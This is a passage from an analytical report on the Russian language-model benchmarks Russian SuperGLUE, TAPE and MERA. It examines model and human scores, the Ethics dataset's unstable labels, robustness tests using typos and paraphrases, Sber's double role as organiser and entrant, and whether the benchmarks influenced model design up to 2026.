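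| Ethics, first scheme | 0.3 / 68.6 | 23.3 / 58.1 | 36.5 / 47.9 | 51.0 / 52.9 |
| Ethics, second scheme | 8.0 / 44.9 | 52.0 / 63.7 | 54.1 / 52.0 | 73.0 / 67.6 |

The models clearly beat guessing only on the two science tasks, RuWorldTree and RuOpenBookQA, where worked examples hardly helped. The largest gain over zero-shot accuracy for any of the three models was 2.1 points, and a single example lowered all three scores on RuWorldTree. Model size mattered more. With no examples, RuGPT3-Large beat RuGPT3-Small by 6.7 points on RuWorldTree and 5.6 on RuOpenBookQA.

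Even these modest scores depend on the format of the question. In 2024 Fenogenova and colleagues gave the same three models filtered versions of both tests, but listed the four options in the prompt and scored the models on the letter of the correct one. Accuracy fell to between 21% and 27%, about the level of guessing. Taktasheva and colleagues used the same prompts for all their models and warned that this could bias the comparison. They had also used labelled training data to choose the prompts, so the zero-shot scores involved some supervision.

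With no examples, the models answered "no" to about 97% of the Winograd items. With one example, all three scored 58.0%, the share of "no" labels in the test. Earlier models had done much the same on RWSD. The team had deliberately left the labels unbalanced.

All three models performed very poorly on MultiQ and CheGeKa. The highest F1 in any setting was 0.18 on MultiQ and 1.0 on CheGeKa. Standard metrics can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, so the researchers also read 100 outputs from each task. They found few correct answers and a lot of irrelevant text.

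However, the MultiQ result is a poor measure of two-step reasoning, because the published prompt contains only the paragraph with the answer and leaves out the one with the linking name. A model asked about the source of the river that the Getar flows into would get an article about the Hrazdan, with nothing to connect the two rivers. The human annotators had both paragraphs. Still, the answer was in the text, so scores this low probably mean that the models could not even produce a short, relevant answer on request.

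The annotators had other advantages. As with Russian SuperGLUE, they trained first, and the team combined several people's answers to each item. The training had 5 to 20 practice items with a pass mark of 60%, and annotators could reopen the instructions and their explained examples at any time. After checking the submissions, the team threw out 25% of those on MultiQ and 15% on CheGeKa. For CheGeKa, it also added annotators' good alternative answers to the answer key. The TAPE paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven and suggests that people could receive 0, 1, 4 or 8 examples too.

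Better preparation is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points on school science questions. But the gap was measured in 2022 on one family of small models. By 2024, Fenogenova and colleagues had found that the open model Mistral scored within three points of humans on their version of RuWorldTree.

The overall averages don't rank these three models consistently. With no examples, RuGPT3-Small leads RuGPT3-Large on average F1 by 27.2 to 18.2, but trails it on average accuracy by 34.6 to 35.7. Most of this reversal comes from the Ethics scores.

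### The Ethics dataset

To build Ethics, the team searched news and fiction for words such as "kill", "give" and "create", and asked Toloka workers to label the short texts it found. The labels cover five concepts from moral philosophy, following an English dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues. Workers used two labelling schemes, marking whether a concept is relevant to the situation in the first and whether the characters live up to it in the second. The percentages are the shares of "yes" labels in the test.

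| Concept | First scheme: is the text about … | Yes | Second scheme: do the characters … | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | good or cruel intentions? | 31.0% | show their best qualities? | 64.7% |
| Law | law, order, routine or tradition? | 34.8% | follow the laws and rules of their time? | 63.5% |
| Morality | something society approves or disapproves of? | 36.8% | do something society approves of? | 78.9% |
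| Justice | karma or justice? | 15.3% | get the reward or punishment they deserve? | 53.0% |
| Utilitarianism | material or emotional gains or losses? | 39.0% | gain without making others much unhappier? | 27.9% |

In one example, a 100-year-old woman gives home-made cookies to a toddler who helped her across a busy road. Under the first scheme, the text is about virtue, justice and utilitarianism, but not law or morality. Under the second, the answer is "yes" for all five, so a text can count as lawful without being about the law.

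Taktasheva and colleagues acknowledged that these judgments are subjective. They noted that people can judge legality by a written code, but morality may depend on public feeling and justice on a person's own outlook. The 481 annotators of the first scheme came from 16 countries, and only 53 were over 50. The researchers also expected the labels to become outdated, because norms in Russian-speaking communities were changing quickly and an act that is legal in one year may be illegal in another. They recommended repeating the annotation from year to year.

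*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raises a more basic objection to machine ethics. It examines Delphi, an English model trained to pass moral judgments, and argues that averaging individual judgments leads to contradictions and that such a model can only approximate the opinions of the people who supplied its data. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports a related criticism, that an average often reflects the majority or the status quo, which does not make it right. It also cites criticism of systems that mix several moral views without stating them.

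TAPE partly avoids the last problem because it uses five separate questions instead of one about right and wrong. But it still combines the annotators' votes into a single label for each question, so the labels are best read as a record of what one group of Toloka workers thought in 2022. When Fenogenova and colleagues reused some of the texts in MERA, they relabelled them and left the task out of the overall score because there is no consensus on ethical criteria.

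On the first scheme, RuGPT3-Large got 68.6% accuracy with no examples, well above the human score of 52.9%. But answering "no" to everything would also get 68.6%, because the labels are "yes" 31.4% of the time on average. The model's F1 of 0.3 shows that it found almost none of the "yes" cases. On the second scheme, where "yes" is more common, it scored only 44.9% with no examples, close to the 42.4% for always answering "no".

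With one example, the three models have identical scores on both schemes, down to the standard deviations. They may all have repeated the label of the example they were shown. Given the label proportions, that strategy should get an accuracy of about 59% and an F1 of about 16 on the first scheme, and the paper reports 59.9% and 14.3. (A copying error in the results table would also produce identical rows.)

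The human scores are also a weak baseline. Answering "yes" to everything would get an F1 of about 47 on the first scheme and 71 on the second, close to the annotators' 51.0 and 73.0. Reported agreement among annotators was around 92%, but that figure comes from a statistical model of each person's reliability. In the pilot studies, three annotators gave the same answer only 36% to 63% of the time, depending on the concept. Because the labels are so unstable, a model's score, high or low, is weak evidence of how well it understands ethics.

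### Typing errors and other alterations

TAPE measures robustness by the attack success rate, the share of a model's correct answers that change after an alteration. Suppose a model gets 200 of 500 questions right, and typing errors change 110 of those 200 answers. The attack success rate is 110/200 = 55%. Accuracy may fall by less than 110/500 = 22 percentage points, because some of the 300 wrong answers may become right.

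The published rates are averages over the two science tasks, the only ones where the models beat guessing. The ranges below cover all three models and all four example counts.

| Alteration | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Swaps letters for neighbours on the keyboard | 50–62% |
| Deletion | Removes random words | 38–50% |
| Word order | Swaps random words | 34–43% |
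| Emoji | Replaces words with matching emoji | 33–42% |
| Paraphrase | Translates the text into English and back | 19–25% |
| Distractors | Replaces wrong options with machine-written ones | 3–19% |

Rules protected names and other essential words, and a similarity check filtered out versions that had drifted too far from the original meaning.

A model that guessed again at random among four options would lose 75% of its correct answers, so typing errors moved these models much of the way toward guessing. The errors did more damage as the number of examples grew. RuGPT3-Large lost 52% of its correct answers with no examples and 62% with eight.

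The effect of distractors on the same model fell from 13% to 3% as the number of examples increased. Distractors may be weak more because of the test's design than because the models are robust. Replacing a wrong option doesn't change the question or the correct option, so the perplexity of the correct answer stays the same. The attack works only if the new option has a lower perplexity than the correct one, and it may replace a plausible wrong answer with an absurd one.

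The alterations also differed in strength. In the paper's sample sentence, the version with typing errors was the least similar to the original, at 82.7% on an automatic measure. But strength cannot explain the whole ranking. The version with deleted words was the most similar, at 96.2%, yet deletion did the second-most damage.

In the subgroup results, the models did worse on longer RuWorldTree questions and on questions for higher school grades. Taktasheva and colleagues suggested that length might matter because the models can process only a limited amount of text at once. But the questions average only about 35 tokens, and the effect of length also appeared when the prompt contained no examples.

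## What the record of use shows about influence

Developers reported Russian SuperGLUE scores for years, and its successor MERA still included tasks from both Russian SuperGLUE and TAPE in 2026. It is much harder to show that anyone designed a model differently because of these benchmarks, or that Russian models improved as a result.

### The leaderboard from 2021 to 2023

In spring 2021, Sber's best listed entry on the Russian SuperGLUE leaderboard, RuGPT3-XL, scored 53.5 out of 100, compared with 67.9 for the Golden Transformer ensemble and 81.1 for humans. On the English SuperGLUE, the best system had already passed the human baseline, by 90.4 to 89.8.

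By 2023, Sber had a much stronger entry in FRED-T5-XL, a text-generation model with 1.7 billion parameters. Zmitrovich and colleagues reported a score of 75.2 for it, compared with 71.1 for YaLM and 69.8 for RuLeanALBERT, both from Yandex. FRED-T5-XL beat both on six tasks and tied on RWSD, but YaLM did better on PARus and RuCoS. FRED-T5-XL also passed the human score on MuSeRC and on RUSSE, where it scored 81.7 and humans scored 80.5.

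The rise from 67.9 to 75.2 overstates the progress. The submission for Golden Transformer, a 2021 ensemble, apparently contained placeholder answers for LiDiRus and RUSSE, and those two tasks account for FRED-T5-XL's entire lead. Golden Transformer scored higher on PARus, MuSeRC, TERRa, DaNetQA and RuCoS. FRED-T5-XL's achievement was coming fairly close on most of these tasks as a single model. Zmitrovich and colleagues compared it only with other non-ensemble models, so 75.2 was not necessarily the top score on the leaderboard.

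The leaderboard also ranked fine-tuned models alongside models that had no training on the tasks. Zmitrovich and colleagues fine-tuned FRED-T5-XL, but they describe the RuGPT3 scores as zero-shot. RuGPT3-Large scored 50.5, while ruRoBERTa-large, a Sber model with half as many parameters, scored 68.1. Because only ruRoBERTa-large was fine-tuned, the gap is a poor measure of which model understands Russian better.

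Fine-tuning can make a large difference on PARus. FRED-T5-XL scored 81.8 after fine-tuning. Fenogenova and colleagues later tested what appears to be the same model without fine-tuning, and it scored 49.8, about the same as random guessing between two choices.

It is unclear whether the Russian SuperGLUE and TAPE sites still accept submissions.

### Measuring speed and memory

In 2021 the organisers added a second leaderboard for speed and memory use, based on a framework called MOROCCO (short for "Model Resource Comparison"). Developers submitted the model itself instead of its answers, packaged in a Docker container with all the software it needed to run. The organisers ran every container on the same type of rented machine, with one Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

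*Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* defines throughput, the number of records a model processes per unit of time, as

Tp = N / (T_N − T_init)

Here N is the number of records, T_N is the time the container takes to process them all, and T_init is the time it takes to process one, most of which is spent loading the model. The organisers used 2,000 records. If a model takes 10 seconds with one record and 30 seconds with 2,000, its throughput is 2,000 / (30 − 10) = 100 records per second. They also ran the container on a single record and noted its peak use of graphics memory. They repeated each measurement five times and took the median.

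The table shows the six models with published measurements. The units are presumably records per second and gigabytes.

| Model | Overall score | Throughput on TERRa | Memory on TERRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuBERT | 52.1 | 297 | 2.39 |
| RuGPT3-Large | 50.5 | 61 | 7.50 |
| RuBERT, conversational | 50.0 | 302 | 2.39 |
| Multilingual BERT | 49.5 | 195 | 2.39 |
| RuGPT3-Medium | 46.8 | 111 | 4.39 |
| RuGPT3-Small | 43.8 | 319 | 2.37 |

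The speed measurements don't support the organisers' conclusion that developers did not have to choose between speed and quality because the best models were also the fastest. RuGPT3-Large had the second-highest score of the six models measured and was the slowest on all nine tasks, while RuGPT3-Small had the lowest score and was the fastest on TERRa. The top three systems on the main leaderboard, including Golden Transformer, had no speed measurements.

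### Sber as organiser and entrant

Sber's researchers ran the Russian SuperGLUE leaderboard and entered their own models. In spring 2021, four of the 12 listed systems were under the team name "sberdevices". Two more were under "AGI NLP", which also appears beside the human baseline and was evidently the organisers' own team. The 2023 paper on Sber's models has 12 authors, five of whom had helped build Russian SuperGLUE, TAPE or both.

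The researchers' affiliation changed from SberDevices to SaluteDevices in the later papers. The papers do not explain the change, but this is probably the same organisation under a new name, since many of the same people appear under both. The GigaChat team, which builds Sber's current models, lists SaluteDevices as its affiliation but uses an annotation tool hosted on a SberDevices web address.

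The main safeguard was that entrants could not see the test answers. The organisers also checked each submission before publishing it and told the entrant whether they had accepted it and, if not, why. These measures protect against outside entrants, but the organisers had the answers. *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* describes no separation between the staff who held them and the staff who trained Sber's models.

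The audits of Russian SuperGLUE criticised its data and scoring, not Sber's double role as the benchmark's developer and a competitor on it. That conflict of interest is a reason for outside checks but is not evidence of misconduct. It also does not seem to have helped Sber much in the rankings, since its best model in 2021 was more than 14 points behind the leader.

### Why the builders moved on to MERA

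By 2024, several of the benchmarks' builders thought Russian needed a new one. In the MERA paper, Fenogenova and colleagues argued that neither Russian SuperGLUE nor TAPE challenged modern models enough. Models were beating the average person on more and more of the Russian SuperGLUE tasks, and neither suite tested newer abilities such as programming.

Their own results support the argument for a new way of testing more than the argument for discarding the old questions. They tested 19 publicly available models, giving each one instructions and at most a few worked examples. The best scores were 53.2 on PARus and 52.3 on RWSD, both close to what guessing would score, so the older tasks were still hard for these models without fine-tuning.

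MERA in fact kept many of those questions. Eight of its 21 tasks came from the earlier suites:

- **From Russian SuperGLUE:** PARus, RCB and RWSD.
- **From TAPE:** MultiQ, ruOpenBookQA, ruWorldTree, CheGeKa and ruEthics.

The team revised several of the tasks. It enlarged the RWSD test from 154 items to 260, split evenly between the two answers, and the MultiQ prompt now includes both paragraphs needed to answer the question.

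MERA also standardized the testing procedure. Each task has several prompts, spread evenly across the questions so that a result doesn't depend on a single wording. On multiple-choice tasks, the model's answer is the option with the highest total probability, without TAPE's adjustment for length.

AI Alliance Russia, an association of technology companies and researchers, led the project. Fenogenova and colleagues presented this collaboration between industry and universities as a way to keep the benchmark independent. But 16 of the paper's 20 authors listed SaluteDevices as an affiliation, so Sber's researchers still played a large part.

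The teams behind MERA and GigaChat also partly overlap. According to *GigaChat Family* (2025), Alena Fenogenova, the lead author of the MERA paper, worked on GigaChat's evaluation and coordinated its research. Nikita Savushkin, another MERA author, worked on GigaChat's fine-tuning data.

MERA has stricter checks than Russian SuperGLUE had. Its rules forbid training on the benchmark's data, and its software logs each test. Before a score appears on the leaderboard, experts check from the logs whether the result is reproducible. But the organisers and supporting experts still have access to the answers, and nobody can tell from the logs what data a developer used in training.

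### Scores on the inherited tasks in 2026

Seven of the eight tasks that MERA inherited from Russian SuperGLUE and TAPE still counted towards its total score in spring 2026. The eighth, ruEthics, remained as an unscored diagnostic. The total was a plain average of 15 tasks, so the inherited tasks made up nearly half of it.

The table compares three models with MERA's human baseline. The Mistral scores come from the 2024 paper. The other scores come from MERA's leaderboard entries *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (2026) and *Human Benchmark* (2023). Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their average.

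| Task | Mistral 7B, 2024 | GigaChat-3.1-Ultra, March 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, May 2026 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARus | 51.8 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 98.2 |
| RCB | 35.8 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| RWSD | 51.2 | 66.2 | 78.1 | 83.5 |
| MultiQ | 9.6 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 91.9 |
| CheGeKa | 1.9 | 55.5 | 38.4 | 68.2 |
| ruOpenBookQA | 73.4 | 93.8 | 95.3 | 87.0 |
| ruWorldTree | 81.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 93.5 |
| Average of the seven | 43.5 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
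| MERA total | 40.0 | 71.2 | 79.2 | 85.2 |

(The 2024 total covers a slightly different set of tasks, and the testing software has changed since then.)

The two science tasks, ruOpenBookQA and ruWorldTree, can no longer separate strong models. The gap between models and people on ruWorldTree is uncertain because MERA lists a human score of 93.5, while the TAPE paper reported about 84, even though MERA states that it reuses TAPE's human results. On RCB, models and human annotators both score around 58. The answer key may be too debatable for anyone to do much better.

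MultiQ and CheGeKa are still informative. GigaChat and Qwen both score at least 40 points below people on MultiQ. On CheGeKa, a Russian quiz, GigaChat leads Qwen by 17 points, which may reflect better knowledge of Russian culture.

On the seven inherited tasks combined, GigaChat is slightly ahead of Qwen. Its eight-point deficit in the total comes entirely from the newer tasks, especially arithmetic, algorithms and programming. On ruMultiAr, a test of multi-step arithmetic, GigaChat scored 48.5 and Qwen 98.8. Part of this gap may be due to the GigaChat team's test instructions, which told the model to answer without showing its working.

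Some leading models have passed the human baseline even on the more difficult inherited tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked first on RWSD and CheGeKa and beat the human score on both, according to MERA's *GPT-5.4* (2026). Its total score was 82.1, below the human baseline of 85.2. By September 2026, the human baseline ranked second overall, behind one system.

Very low scores can be misleading. MERA's *GPT-5.2* (2025) shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked fifth on ruOpenBookQA but 274th on PARus. The smallest GigaChat 2 model scored 36.9 on RWSD in 2025, although always giving the same answer would have scored 50. Both models may have given answers in a form that the scoring software did not accept.

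On 1 September 2026, the organisers launched MERA Text 2.0 with 12 new private tests, none of them presented as carried over from an earlier benchmark. AI Alliance (2026) explained that top models now matched or exceeded people on several of the older tests and that the strongest models' scores were increasingly close together.

MERA Text 2.0 keeps some of the old ideas. One of its new tests, LIMUR, covers reference resolution, as RWSD did, and another covers Russian cultural knowledge. The benchmark combines the scores within each of its four categories with a geometric mean, one of the alternatives to a plain average that Shavrina and Malykh tried in 2021.

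### Whether the benchmarks changed the models

Developers used these benchmarks to compare and promote their models, as Sber did with FRED-T5-XL. Later GigaChat reports cite MERA. The GigaChat team advertised a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra as "top-1 on MERA", with a score of 68.3. The next version, GigaChat-3.1-Ultra, scored 71.2 but ranked only 22nd on the leaderboard because other models had improved faster.

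Groups outside Sber also used MERA to choose models to compare with their own. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) introduces a model with 1.5 billion parameters and compares it with models of similar size from the MERA leaderboard. Most of these were foreign models that other developers had adapted to Russian, including a version of Qwen with a retrained tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. Gamayun had the highest score, 38.1, and the next model scored 36.8.

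A leaderboard entry does not always mean that the model's developer used the benchmark. The 2021 leaderboard listed DeepPavlov as the team for three entries, but one was Google's multilingual BERT. RuBERT dates from 2019, a year before Russian SuperGLUE, so the benchmark could not have influenced its original design. The scores for Yandex's models measure their performance but do not show why Yandex's engineers built them as they did.

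There is less evidence that the benchmarks affected how models were designed. Zmitrovich and colleagues based their choices of architecture and training method on earlier studies of models such as BERT and GPT-3. They did use Russian SuperGLUE's validation sets to choose fine-tuning settings, but fine-tuning adapts a finished model to the test.

The most direct evidence of influence comes from GigaChat. During fine-tuning, the team saved several versions of each model and chose among them partly by benchmark scores. *GigaChat Family* lists MERA among those benchmarks, alongside tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The tasks MERA inherited could therefore have affected which versions Sber released, but the paper does not state how much weight MERA had.

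The same paper names RWSD as a weakness. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 64.2 on it in 2025, and GigaChat-3.1-Ultra scored 66.2 in 2026. The test has 260 items, so the difference is about five answers, too few to show that the team had fixed the problem.

A later release suggests that Sber did not treat MERA scores as decisive. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 67.3 on MERA, down from 71.2 for version 3.1, while its average over 15 benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 60.1. Sber still launched it as its flagship model, as Mitchell (2026) reported in July in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*. The GigaChat team's published results for the model include neither Russian SuperGLUE nor TAPE as a separate benchmark.

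Rising scores are also poor evidence that the benchmarks made models better, because increases in computing power and training text over the same period could explain the improvement on their own. Sber trained its basic ruBERT model for 8 days on 16 graphics processors, and FRED-T5-XL for 45 days on 112 newer ones, which is about 39 times as much processor time, even before allowing for the faster hardware. It also trained FRED-T5-XL on ten times as much text.

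The success of foreign models on MERA supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 both scored higher overall than GigaChat-3.1-Ultra, and the MERA team submitted the results for both foreign models. There is no sign that OpenAI or Alibaba designed these models with Russian SuperGLUE or TAPE in mind.
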